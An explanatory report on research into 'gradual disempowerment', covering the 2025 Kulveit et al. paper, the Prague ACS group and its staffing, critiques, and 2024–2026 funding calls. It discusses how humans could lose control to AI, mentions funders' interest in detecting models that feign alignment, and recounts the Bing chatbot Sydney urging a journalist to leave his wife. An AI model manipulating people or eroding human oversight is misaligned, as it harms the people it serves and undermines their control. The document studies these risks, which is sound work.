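# Workshops, research groups and funding for gradual disempowerment research since 2025

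## What gradual disempowerment is, and how to count support for it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues named the idea in their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*. Earlier writing on AI catastrophe mostly concerned an abrupt seizure of power by a system its makers had failed to control. In gradual disempowerment, people can end up with little influence even if every AI follows its instructions faithfully.

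Workshops, grants and training places followed the paper. They are hard to add up because the subject's boundaries are unclear and because money offered for a broader field may not go to gradual disempowerment research.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Despite the wars and pollution they have caused, economies and governments have on balance served people tolerably well. Populations have grown, and people have become richer and live longer. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of cause. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which gives them some reason to look after people whatever the voters want. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and ideas have so far needed human minds to spread.

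AI that can do the work removes the dependence. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the six, described the political side of this to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because educated, free citizens made for stronger armies and richer economies. Historians would dispute how much of the rise of democracy this explains, but the argument only requires that it explain some of it.

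*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how people could lose control to AI without anyone choosing that outcome. A financial firm adopts AI traders and beats its rivals, a politician takes on AI advisers and wins, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's share price falls when its board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and officials no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Meanwhile, the AI systems pursue measures of success such as profit or hours of attention harder than human staff did, even though these measures never quite matched what is good for people.

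Culture is the least intuitive part of the argument. A belief system that left its followers idle or dead used to lose out to others because it lost the people who passed it on. That check weakens once AI systems produce and pass on much of the culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes otherwise critical of the paper, accepts this point and describes it as worrying.

### A state that lives on AI profits

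Taxes illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a country's treasury collects 100 billion a year, with 80 billion coming from wages and what wage-earners buy, and 20 billion from company profits. If everyone stops work for a month, production stops too, and the treasury loses about a twelfth of its annual income, which ministers notice. Ministers also have a financial reason to fund schools and clinics, since healthy, trained workers pay more tax.

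Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The treasury now collects 200 billion a year, of which 190 billion comes from the profits of firms that run on AI and 10 billion from the people who still have jobs. A month-long general strike costs it less than 1 billion, under half of one per cent of its income, so ministers have more to fear from a dispute with the owners of the data centres. The country could afford much better schools than before, but its ministers no longer have a fiscal reason to build them.

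Citizens of this country still have the vote, but Duvenaud says in his interview with Wiblin that they would then have to rely on votes and protest alone. Millions of unemployed people with plenty of free time would campaign for a larger share of the AI income, giving the government a motive to restrict protest. The government would also have one less reason to hold back, because people would no longer need to move about freely to get to work.

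States of roughly this kind already exist. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on income from oil or other resources and depend little on taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the comparison. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, goes further and lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a good deal of oil money on subsidies and public jobs. The Gulf monarchies illustrate the worry better than the paper suggests, since their citizens live fairly comfortably but have little say over how they are governed. Norway is a counterexample, because it had a working democracy before it had oil and kept it afterwards. So a state's source of revenue affects how much say its citizens have but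 doesn't determine it, and a country that enters the AI transition with strong institutions may have some protection.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, complained in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a post of February 2025, that replies to the problem tend to move it from one system to another. An economist who is told that people will lose their earning power says the state will redistribute. If asked why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do so, the answer is democratic culture. If asked what keeps that culture friendly to people when AI systems write most of it, the answer may well be economic policy again. Each reply is sensible by itself, but the same cause weakens all these systems at once, and each remedy increases reliance on the next system. In the invented country, redistribution makes every household dependent on the treasury when the treasury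 no longer needs them.

This is also why the paper calls the loss "effectively irreversible". People who wanted their influence back would have to use strikes, boycotts, elections or persuasion, and all of these weaken as disempowerment proceeds.

### Objections, and the edges of the subject

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic step. It argues that if human labour earns nothing and AIs own nothing, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than half. It accepts that ownership would be very unequal and that states would lose much of their incentive to serve ordinary citizens, but it doubts that everyone would lose power. If engineers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask a truthful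 AI where events were heading and agree to stop. It guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also recommends leaving much of the work for later, since people will have time to notice a gradual problem and more capable AI to help with it.

Duvenaud has a partial answer on ownership. He told Wiblin that the English aristocracy held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet somehow missed most of the new wealth. He concedes that he has no decisive argument that human owners would fare the same way. The disagreement is about how much competition constrains the people at the very top, and neither side has evidence that measures this. For anyone outside that small group, the two outcomes would feel much the same, and the objection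 does not weaken the tax example.

Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences. He finds that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and that its society slides towards ruin without serious opposition. Past technologies provoked movements and counter-movements that changed their course. People in the invented country would presumably call a strike before strikes became harmless. This seems a strong objection to how smoothly the scenario unfolds, but a weaker one to its direction, because opposition can fail.

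These disputes affect the funding totals. If gradual disempowerment is mainly a way of looking at concentrated power, then research on AI-assisted coups belongs to the same subject and the totals grow. *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, a post announcing another 80,000 Hours profile, leaves open the relative importance of deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment, and the "intelligence curse", the essayists Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's name for the loss of incentives to invest in people once AI does the work. The workable test is what a group or funder has written about its purpose, which is crude but which readers can check.

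### Why the work falls between fields

Kulveit and colleagues published *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper makes claims about tax bases and the origins of democracy, which are unusual subjects for a machine learning conference. 80,000 Hours suggests that people trained in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science could contribute, as well as people who know AI. Probably no single university department covers all of these fields.

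Machine learning researchers can study some parts of gradual disempowerment with their own tools. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with chatbots, and links them to the larger scenario through teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outperform unaided people but their output drifts from what the people involved value, important work drifts from those values too, even before any AI acts alone. This approach doesn't cover treasuries or legislatures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models how various AI risks could unfold. It places much of the remedy in how society absorbs AI and how people meet their needs, rather than in the technology itself, and labour ministries know more about those subjects than AI laboratories do.

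Potential funders and researchers have their own reasons not to get involved. Kulveit guessed in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and thought it was hard to pitch in a grant proposal because it spans several disciplines. He also observed that careers and funding in AI safety had developed around other views of the risk. These are one participant's impressions from early 2025, and he has an interest in the subject getting more attention. Duvenaud's experience is consistent with Kulveit's impressions. He told 80,000 Hours that tenure let him take up a research direction in which he perhaps had no particular expertise, and that colleagues in economics, statistics and philosophy tended to doubt that AI could ever do their jobs. He thought AI companies could help monitor the problem, but that solving it was beyond their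 scope.

Gradual disempowerment is also hard to measure, so a grants officer who wants a measurable outcome will find easier projects to fund. Duvenaud suggested, half seriously, that a falling rate of sexually transmitted disease might be a sign of disempowerment, since it could mean that people had stopped meeting each other, but it could equally mean better public health. The share of national income that goes to humans seems a firmer indicator, but in a world of human-AI hybrids someone would have to decide what counts as a human.

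### Workshops, groups, calls, fellowships and jobs

A subject gains an institutional base when people can count on having time, colleagues and pay to work on it. A workshop provides the least support, since it gathers people for only a day or so before they return to their employers. A research group keeps people together for years and can train newcomers. A call for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for money on stated topics. It shows what the funder is willing to consider, which may differ from what it eventually funds. A fellowship pays someone, often early in their career, to work on a problem for a fixed period, usually with a supervisor. A job lasts longer, but a job advertisement shows only that an employer intended to hire.

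Head counts mix all of these together, so labour is better measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers who add up to one. Four fellows who each work for three months make one FTE over a year. A one-day workshop with sixty people comes to about 0.27 FTE at 220 working days a year, excluding preparation. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and puts the figure for many other risks in the tens. These are head counts, with no indication of how many people work part-time.

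### Dedicated, adjacent and eligible money

Funding falls into three categories that should be counted separately. Dedicated funding goes to a group or project that states gradual disempowerment as a main subject. Adjacent funding goes to an organisation that took part in this work but mainly does something else. Eligible funding is the total amount offered in a funding call whose terms allowed this work, whether or not the funder supported any.

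The same money can fall under all of these headings, as an invented example shows. A foundation offers $10 million for research on how advanced AI will affect society. Its call doesn't mention gradual disempowerment, but a proposal on the subject would qualify, so the whole $10 million is eligible. A think tank wins $1 million of it. Nearly all of the think tank's ten full-time staff work on export controls for computer chips, but one researcher spends half her time on gradual disempowerment and helped run a workshop. The $1 million is therefore adjacent. If the grant agreement reserves $100,000 for her project, that $100,000 is dedicated and the other $900,000 stays adjacent. The $1 million is part of the $10 million, so adding the two would count it twice.

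The stage of a payment also matters, because an offer, a recommendation and a payment can each appear in a headline as "funding". The foundation offered $10 million when it opened the call. Its advisers may then have recommended the $1 million, and the think tank may have received it months later, or received less because the donor changed his mind.

General support causes the most uncertainty. It is a grant to an organisation that is not tied to one project, so the recipient may spend it on salaries, rent or an entirely different programme. If the think tank's $1 million was general support, with nothing reserved for gradual disempowerment, one could divide it by staff time. Half an FTE out of ten would give 5 per cent, or $50,000. But that is an average, and the grant's actual effect may have been different. The director may have used it to hire a second researcher on gradual disempowerment,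 or to cover a shortfall in the export-control budget, in which case it added nothing to work on the subject. The count can also overstate support when a group has gradual disempowerment among its main stated subjects, because general support for that group counts as dedicated in full, including whatever it spends on its other interests. Without the recipient's internal accounts, an outsider can say only that the amount spent on the subject is somewhere between zero and the whole grant.

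## The research groups behind the January 2025 paper

Jan Kulveit wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five co-authors while running the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), which he founded at Charles University in Prague in 2022. ACS is the obvious place to look for people paid to work on the subject, although its agenda started from a broader question and the phrase "gradual disempowerment" came later.

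### A research group in Prague

Kulveit had previously been a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks. He has a doctorate in physics and worked on modelling the Covid-19 pandemic, according to his biography on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The academic side of ACS belongs to the university's Center for Theoretical Studies (CTS), a small institute with specialists in fields as far apart as statistical physics and cultural anthropology. A non-profit also supports the group, which lets it pay competitive salaries. Students could write a master's or doctoral thesis at ACS, so they could work on AI safety without giving up an academic career.

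Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak formed the core of the group at its launch, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as initial collaborators. The group already had its funding, partly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and was looking for researchers and a project manager.

The founding idea of ACS was the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations. The AI should do what its developer intended, the developer should serve the hospital, and the hospital should serve its patients. Each of these relationships can fail separately. Most alignment research dealt only with the boundary between developer and AI, often assuming that an AI with the right goals would then solve the political problems. ACS thought it quite likely that the problems interact. For example, an AI that is very good at modelling and persuading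 people would affect politics even if it faithfully obeyed its developer.

One critic replied at the time that the boundary between developers and their AI was far harder and deadlier than all the others, and that people were drifting towards the others because they looked more solvable. This is a serious objection if the first very powerful AI is likely to kill everyone. But if engineers make AI systems obedient, or obedient enough to sell, how people fare depends on the other boundaries, which gradual disempowerment is a claim about.

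ACS also wanted to know what an AI should do when the people instructing it want conflicting things. Kulveit discussed this with the podcast host Daniel Filan in May 2024, in *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. His example was Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which tried to persuade a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Most people saw this as a plain failure of alignment, but Kulveit pointed out that the journalist presumably wanted a good story and got one, and that Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot while also wanting no bad press. An AI given many conflicting instructions will resolve the conflict somehow, and almost any result will match something that somebody wanted.

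### Agents composed of other agents

The most ambitious part of the agenda was a theory of hierarchical agency, which concerns agents composed of other agents. Kulveit follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in counting something as an agent if a description of it in terms of goals is short and useful. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat. By the same test, a company that "wants to enter the Chinese market" is an agent, and so is each of its employees.

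Game theory describes how agents on the same level deal with one another, such as two companies or two countries. Kulveit thinks there is no comparably good mathematics for the relationship between a company and the people in it. Social choice theory, which studies voting among other things, covers how individual preferences add up to a collective decision, but it can't easily express a company's wish for more loyal employees. Market models represent influence in both directions, but their traders mostly just buy and sell, while real members of an organisation also advise, deceive and befriend one another.

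Comparing preferences alone would not reveal a problem in a cult, because the members approve of what they are doing and their preferences agree with the cult's. Yet most outsiders would say that the members have lost something to the organisation. Kulveit describes this loss as agency moving from the parts to the whole. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable.

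In *Hierarchical agency*, Kulveit wrote that a good theory should represent the whole and its parts as the same kind of mathematical object, allow them to hold different beliefs, and allow each level to have goals about the other. He hoped that such a theory could eventually give a formal meaning to a large agent being kind to the smaller ones inside it. The piece is an edited conversation with the chatbot Claude, a format he chose after several attempts at a conventional introduction stalled. He worried that the work at ACS had moved too far from mainstream AI safety for others to follow, and listed among the drawbacks that funders could not understand it. One reader agreed that systems of many agents were important but was not entirely convinced that hierarchy was the right way to think about them.

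### From hierarchical agency to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit went through most of the economic and political argument of the January 2025 paper in his conversation with Filan eight months before the paper came out. He began by describing companies and states as agents whose thinking happens mostly in human brains, although spreadsheets and other software already do some of it. As AI improves, a company can move more and more of this thinking to AI. It remains the same company, with much the same goals, while the people in it matter less to what it does.

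He then argued, as the paper later would, that companies and states are nice to people partly because they need them, and that if human brains become less useful, "we will lose this niceness by default." The phrase "by default" implies that laws or deliberate design might preserve the niceness, and a theory of hierarchical agency would help specify what such a design should preserve.

A hypothetical insurance company shows how this could happen with perfectly obedient AI. The company employs 1,000 people to assess claims. When its managers decide to reject more valid claims, some assessors work slowly, some talk to journalists and some resign. The company can't process claims without them, so the managers back down. Ten years later, the company has 20 assessors, and AI systems handle nearly all the claims. The managers try the policy again, and the AI systems apply it as instructed. The staff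 have lost an informal check on the company's behaviour, even though nobody has seized the company. The managers may lose their influence too, if rival insurers do better by leaving such decisions to AI.

If the same thing happens in enough companies and ministries, the result is gradual disempowerment. The argument depends on a "smooth takeoff", in which AI improves steadily and many organisations have time to adopt it. If one laboratory suddenly got far ahead, its AI could determine the outcome before the insurer had replaced many assessors. Kulveit told Filan he did not think the world was on that path.

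Kulveit called the theory of hierarchical agency a moonshot and did not claim to have the mathematics for it. The arguments above do not need that mathematics. They use hierarchical agency as a way of looking at institutions, so someone who thinks the formal project is hopeless can still accept the argument about the insurer.

In May 2024 the group was working mainly on the mathematics of agents with limited reasoning power and on experiments with language models, according to Kulveit, who said it was slightly overstretched. *InterLab* introduced the software that ACS built for language-model experiments in which several AI agents interact. In one test case, a car sale, a buyer's AI assistant shouldn't accept a deal merely because the seller's AI insists that it is wonderful, but it may do so because language models learn to be helpful. This research bears on a future in which AI systems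 deal with each other on people's behalf, though it would be a stretch to count all of it as work on gradual disempowerment.

### The six authors and their employers

Three of the paper's six authors had a connection with ACS at some point, and the others came from elsewhere.

| Author | Institution at the time of the paper | What the institution is |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Kulveit | ACS, Charles University | Academic research group in Prague |
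| Raymond Douglas | Telic Research | Research organisation with little public presence |
| Nora Ammann | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | British government agency that funds research |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus | A non-profit and a forecasting website |
| David Krueger | Mila, University of Montreal | Academic AI institute |
| David Duvenaud | University of Toronto | University |

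Kulveit and Douglas led the work, as The Decoder's *Study warns* reported when the paper appeared. Kulveit is the only one of the six whose job clearly covered the subject, since he ran a group that studied how people, AI systems and institutions interact. Douglas's job at Telic Research may also have covered it, but the organization's website and staff list, if they exist, are hard to find, so it is unclear what he was employed to do or whether anyone else worked there.

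Ammann had worked half-time at ACS as a researcher and research manager while she built up PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for people who apply ideas from other sciences to AI. By May 2024 she had moved most of her time to PIBBSS and remained an affiliate of ACS. ARIA employed her for its own reasons, and Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute had their own reasons for working with Turan. Krueger and Duvenaud were academics who led research groups. Academics at their level largely choose what to study, so the paper was part of their jobs, as it probably wasn't for Turan, but neither held a post created for it. The author list therefore shows that people at seven institutions were interested in gradual disempowerment, but not that all seven institutions paid for research on it.

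The paper went online at the end of January 2025. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, later accepted it as a position paper, a category for papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The ICML version has the same six authors and takes up eleven pages of the proceedings.

Reviewers accept a position paper if they find its argument worth discussing, even if they aren't convinced it is correct. Acceptance still helps doctoral students in machine learning who want to work on the subject, because they can now cite a publication that a supervisor will recognise. The authors can also list it in grant applications.

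### ACS after the paper

Kulveit described ACS to Filan as "a rather small group" and named Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel and Ammann as collaborators. In December 2025, CTS's page on this area of research, *Natural and artificial intelligence*, listed Kulveit, those four and Marek Hudík, one more name than the university's list had nineteen months earlier.

These lists name contributors but don't give their hours. Ammann was on the second list although her affiliation on the January 2025 paper was ARIA, so six names certainly don't mean six full-time equivalents. Barasz and Leech were on neither list. They had started as collaborators, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean that either left a job.

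Douglas isn't on the university's list either, although he did move to ACS. His profile on the forum LessWrong, *Raymond Douglas*, described him as a researcher at ACS in March 2026, and by August MATS's *Raymond Douglas* listed him as a senior researcher. He may have joined after December 2025, or the non-profit side of ACS may employ him, in which case the university would have no reason to list him. Douglas was the only person who connected Telic Research with the subject, and it no longer appears as his affiliation. There is no sign that Telic Research continued this work without him.

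Kulveit's advertisement *ACS is hiring*, dated 23 October 2025, is the clearest evidence that ACS wanted to expand. It offered several full-time research posts in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, on contracts of one to two years at $80,000 to $300,000. One of the three roles was "Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow". The fellow would have a lot of freedom and could work on economic models, the theory of interactions among many agents, or history. The other two roles concerned the psychology of AI systems: how they understand themselves, how they behave in groups, and how ideologies might spread between them.

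The salary range covered all three roles, so it doesn't show what the gradual disempowerment fellow would earn. If ACS filled that post, it added one FTE. Kulveit said at the time that the psychology team would work closely together and be more loosely connected to the gradual disempowerment research, and that ACS was small enough for people to join any work that interested them. This makes it hard to work out how staff time was divided between subjects.

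The advertisement shows that by October 2025 ACS had publicly made gradual disempowerment one of its main subjects, so general support for ACS from around then counts as dedicated money under the definition used here. Support from its early years is harder to classify, because the founding agenda led towards the subject without naming it. Even in December 2025, the university's page described the group's field more broadly, as complex systems of natural and artificial intelligence and models of AI risk.

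### What the authors did next

Readers of the January 2025 paper soon asked what anyone could do about the problem. Douglas responded in May 2025 with *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list he wrote after discussions with Duvenaud, Krueger and Kulveit. He described the projects as work he would do himself if he had much more time, or would find helpful if someone else did it well. The list suggests that the authors then had more projects than people to work on them, as Kulveit had said of ACS a year earlier.

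Over the following year Douglas helped to announce and summarise workshops on LessWrong, and he published four monthly roundups of news and research on gradual disempowerment there, from October 2025 to January 2026. No further roundup had appeared by mid-June 2026. From February onwards most of the titles on his LessWrong profile concern AI personas, introspection and the identity of AI models, which are closer to the psychology roles in the ACS advertisement. The first roundup received 121 points from the forum's readers and the fourth received 38. Forum votes are a poor measure of readership, but these don't suggest that the audience for the series was growing.

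He has not necessarily dropped the subject. Some of the research on AI personas may bear on how culture could come to depend less on people, one of the three parts of the original argument. But the change shows why it is risky to count an ACS researcher, even one of the paper's two lead authors, as one FTE on gradual disempowerment for a whole year.

His profile also includes a January 2026 post on disempowerment in real-world AI use, the subject of *Who's in Charge?*. That paper separates ordinary deference to AI from what it calls situational disempowerment. Someone who lets a chatbot check the arithmetic on a tax return has deferred to it and lost nothing. Deference becomes disempowering when it leads people to act on a false picture of their situation or on a judgement that was never really their own. This may happen when a user asks a chatbot whether a friend is manipulating them, accepts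 the verdict and ends the friendship. The distinction gives researchers something to look for in conversations, which the larger scenario of gradual disempowerment has lacked. But the paper treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens in a single conversation, and a society could lose its tax base to AI even if very few of these harmful conversations took place.

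In Toronto, Duvenaud continued to work with the Prague authors and speak publicly about the problem. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he admitted that the research was at an early stage and pointed to several projects that might move it forward. One was to train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and ask them to predict what came next. Researchers could compare the predictions with what happened, and a method that did well might help forecast the effects of today's policies. Another was an index to track how much influence people are losing, which would have to address the measurement problems Duvenaud has raised.

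The university would pay Duvenaud's salary whatever he studied, so his group has contributed labour that a search for grants would miss. Nobody outside the group can say how much, because no staff list, job advertisement or public statement shows how many of his students or staff have worked on gradual disempowerment.

It is less clear whether the paper led anyone to found a new organisation for the subject. Other organisations took an interest without making it their main work. Forethought's *Is gradual disempowerment inevitable*, for instance, is a podcast interview with Douglas. The growth that can be traced was at ACS, which was already three years old when it advertised for a gradual disempowerment fellow.

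## Calls for proposals open to this work in 2025

Anyone seeking funding in 2025 for one of Raymond Douglas's project ideas had to apply to a funder whose call was for something else. Four web searches found no call from 2025 or 2026 that named gradual disempowerment. A funder may have invited applicants privately, or a small call may not have appeared online, but the searches would probably have found a large public one.

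Funders offered tens of millions of dollars for related subjects, and some of their terms left room for work on gradual disempowerment. Such work was at most eligible for this money, and how much a researcher could realistically have won depended on the wording of each call.

### Power in too few hands

The non-profit Future of Life Institute (FLI) issued a call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offering up to $4 million for work against the concentration of power through AI. It reviewed applications at the end of July and the end of October 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out.

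FLI feared a world in which a few companies or governments control AI and most people are "economically irrelevant and politically impotent". It also described a world with no human in charge, although it expected superintelligent systems to bring that about quickly. Its suggested topics included agency in a world where labour has no value, ways to redistribute wealth other than tax, and new ways to find out what the public wants. An economist studying the tax base of an automated country could easily have applied under these topics. FLI was unlikely to fund projects that would hand power to AI systems, or that only put more effort into existing remedies for concentrated power.

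FLI chose 13 projects. Most of those it has described concern familiar kinds of power. They include journalism about AI companies' lobbying and a framework for weighing national security in antitrust cases. The project closest to gradual disempowerment is Formation Research's study of "lock-in", in which a power structure becomes fixed for a very long time. Formation Research planned to estimate the probability of different lock-in scenarios and build a benchmark for how much AI systems add to the risk. This overlaps with the claim that gradual disempowerment is effectively irreversible, but lock-in also includes cases in which a person keeps power, such as a dictator who uses AI to rule for centuries. Another project, an index of how AI helps to concentrate power in democracies and dictatorships, could be just as useful to people who study gradual disempowerment, since they have few measurements.

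Neither award counts as dedicated money. FLI describes the projects without giving amounts. It had expected to spend $100,000 to $500,000 on each project and between $1 million and $4 million in total. If it allocated the full $4 million, the average was about $308,000. Some of the money might come from a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which FLI can only recommend grants. The charity makes its own checks before it pays.

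### Many agents at once

Two smaller funders were interested in interactions among many people and AI systems. In *Research Grants 2025*, the Cooperative AI Foundation set out the terms of a round whose winners it expected to choose by May 2025. It did not publish the round's total funding. Its earlier grants had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000, and early-career researchers could request up to £100,000.

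The foundation wanted work on problems among several AI agents, or among several people and at least one AI. It generally refused projects about making one AI serve one person, because it thought the most important failures of cooperation occur between agents with different objectives. The ACS experiments with AI assistants haggling over a car would have suited this call, but a study of where a government gets its revenue would not. One example the foundation gave of work it especially wanted was AI tools that help very large populations make decisions together. Such tools might help people keep some of their political influence. The foundation did not accept educational or advocacy projects in this round.

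When the Cooperative AI Foundation updated its list of awards in July 2025, it had not yet published four of that year's grants. The round is not known to have funded any research on gradual disempowerment.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), with a deadline every quarter. Proposals had to fit one of four areas: automated research and forecasting, brain technology, computer security, and safe interaction among many agents. Foresight listed general alignment research among the common exclusions.

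David Duvenaud's proposed experiment with language models trained on old text could plausibly have qualified as a forecasting method relevant to safe AGI. The many-agents area covered game theory between humans and AIs, and principal-agent problems, which arise when someone acts on another person's behalf but has different interests. A model of how ministers lose control of the AI systems that advise them would fit this area. Foresight also wanted results within one to three years, which is difficult for research on a process that could take decades, though a model or dataset could be ready in time.

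The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security listed a past award for a project to build AI agents that cooperate better and show "reduced disempowerment behaviors". This seems to mean agents that are less inclined to take options away from others. Gradual disempowerment could still happen in a society full of such agents, so anyone counting grants by searching databases for "disempowerment" would find this award and have to decide whether to include it.

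### Open Philanthropy's two calls

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, though staff considered late ones until 15 July, with a high bar.

Open Philanthropy mainly worried that an AI system might develop goals that conflict with those of its developers and users. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require such a conflict, so most of the 21 research areas had little to do with it. These included tools for reading a model's internal workings and tests for models that only pretend to share their developers' goals.

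The obvious exception was an area for conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI. One example project was to identify and discuss a neglected way powerful AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and a paper on gradual disempowerment would fit that description. But Open Philanthropy set a high bar for this area and two others, and encouraged applicants who had another option to choose that instead.

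The same area covered the nature of agency and how to identify agents, which was close to Jan Kulveit's interest in agents composed of other agents. Coefficient Giving warned that the topic had historically held "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that its staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones. Kulveit had complained of the same difficulty from the applicant's side.

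An even split of the $40 million across 21 areas would have given each about $1.9 million. The conceptual area presumably got much less, because Open Philanthropy firmly steered people away from it. A researcher on gradual disempowerment was eligible for the whole $40 million but had no realistic chance at most of it. No award on the subject from this call is known.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance suited the subject better. It covered six areas: technical governance, government policy, the policies of AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. Strategic analysis included research into threat models, meaning accounts of how AI could lead to disaster. Open Philanthropy would also fund fellowships, workshops and the general costs of an existing organisation, so a group that wanted to hold a meeting on gradual disempowerment could have applied.

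Open Philanthropy required proposals to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Work that might generally improve how society adopts AI was not enough. This distinction is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment, because the theory is that ordinary adoption leads to the catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's list of extreme risks, which it presented as incomplete, included permanent human disempowerment, but only as a result of misaligned AI.

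Open Philanthropy did not state how much it would give in total. It usually preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year, and it suggested that people with smaller projects try other funders first, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its main partner, Good Ventures, or one of more than 20 other donors might fund a successful application. These donors typically funded only a narrow subset of what Open Philanthropy recommended to them, so its approval did not guarantee funding from them.

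Coefficient Giving closed its governance call on 25 January 2026, according to the final version of its *Request for Proposals*. It expected to give more to AI governance that year, but its staff would spend more of their time looking for gaps themselves. This could help a neglected subject if someone on the staff believes in it, but for researchers the staff don't know, it is probably worse than an open call.

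### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and took applications until 10 September, according to the timeline in its *How to apply*. AISI and its partners started the project with over £15 million. The partners included AI companies, philanthropic funders and ARIA, the British research agency where Nora Ammann worked.

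The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* set two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. The institute welcomed economists and other outsiders, and applicants could propose questions that were not on its list if they addressed one of these challenges. This left little room for research on dangers from obedient AI systems and the institutions around them.

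In its guidance, *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), an earlier British grants programme distinguished work on AI models from work on the wider systems they affect, and asked for the second kind. Because gradual disempowerment is a claim about those wider systems, the programme's focus was a better match than the Alignment Project's, although it came before the gradual disempowerment paper.

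The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the results in February 2026. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

AISI described only three of the 60 funded projects in detail. Of these, the closest to gradual disempowerment research is by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and they plan to apply this to the institutions around AI systems already in use. They will also study how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time. Their results could help someone design a ministry in which officials keep real control over AI advisers. But the project's stated aim is to align and control AI,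 so it is at most related to gradual disempowerment research. One of the other 57 projects may be a closer match.

A British government announcement of 20 February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described the £27 million as money that would "be made available". By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* put the amount awarded in the first round at over £27 million, for over 60 projects. Both can be true, since the institute may have committed the whole fund, but neither source shows how much had reached the researchers. If 60 projects shared £27 million, the average grant was £450,000, in a round where grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

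AISI had also promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to run other academic grants.

### The calls of 2026

The closest thing to a call for gradual disempowerment research came in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* covered twelve areas and closed on 2 July. Longview expected typical grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year, for 6 to 18 months, but did not state the total funding available. It also offered career funding, usually for about three months, to people wanting to enter the field. In the launch post, *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, a Longview programme officer called extreme power concentration possibly one of the most important and neglected problems in the world.

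Some of Longview's reasoning closely resembles that of the January 2025 paper, such as the concern that automation removes soldiers, officials and judges who might object or resign. One of the twelve areas concerned governments that come to depend on income from AI and so become "fiscally disconnected" from their citizens. This is the rentier state problem under another name, the "intelligence resource curse". Longview invited proposals for economic models, data collection and designs for sturdier institutions.

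However, Longview wanted proposals that focused tightly on a different problem, which it defined as a small group of people gaining durable control over everyone else. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such group. A researcher could study the early stages of both outcomes with the same data, but would have to present the work to Longview as a study of who gains power.

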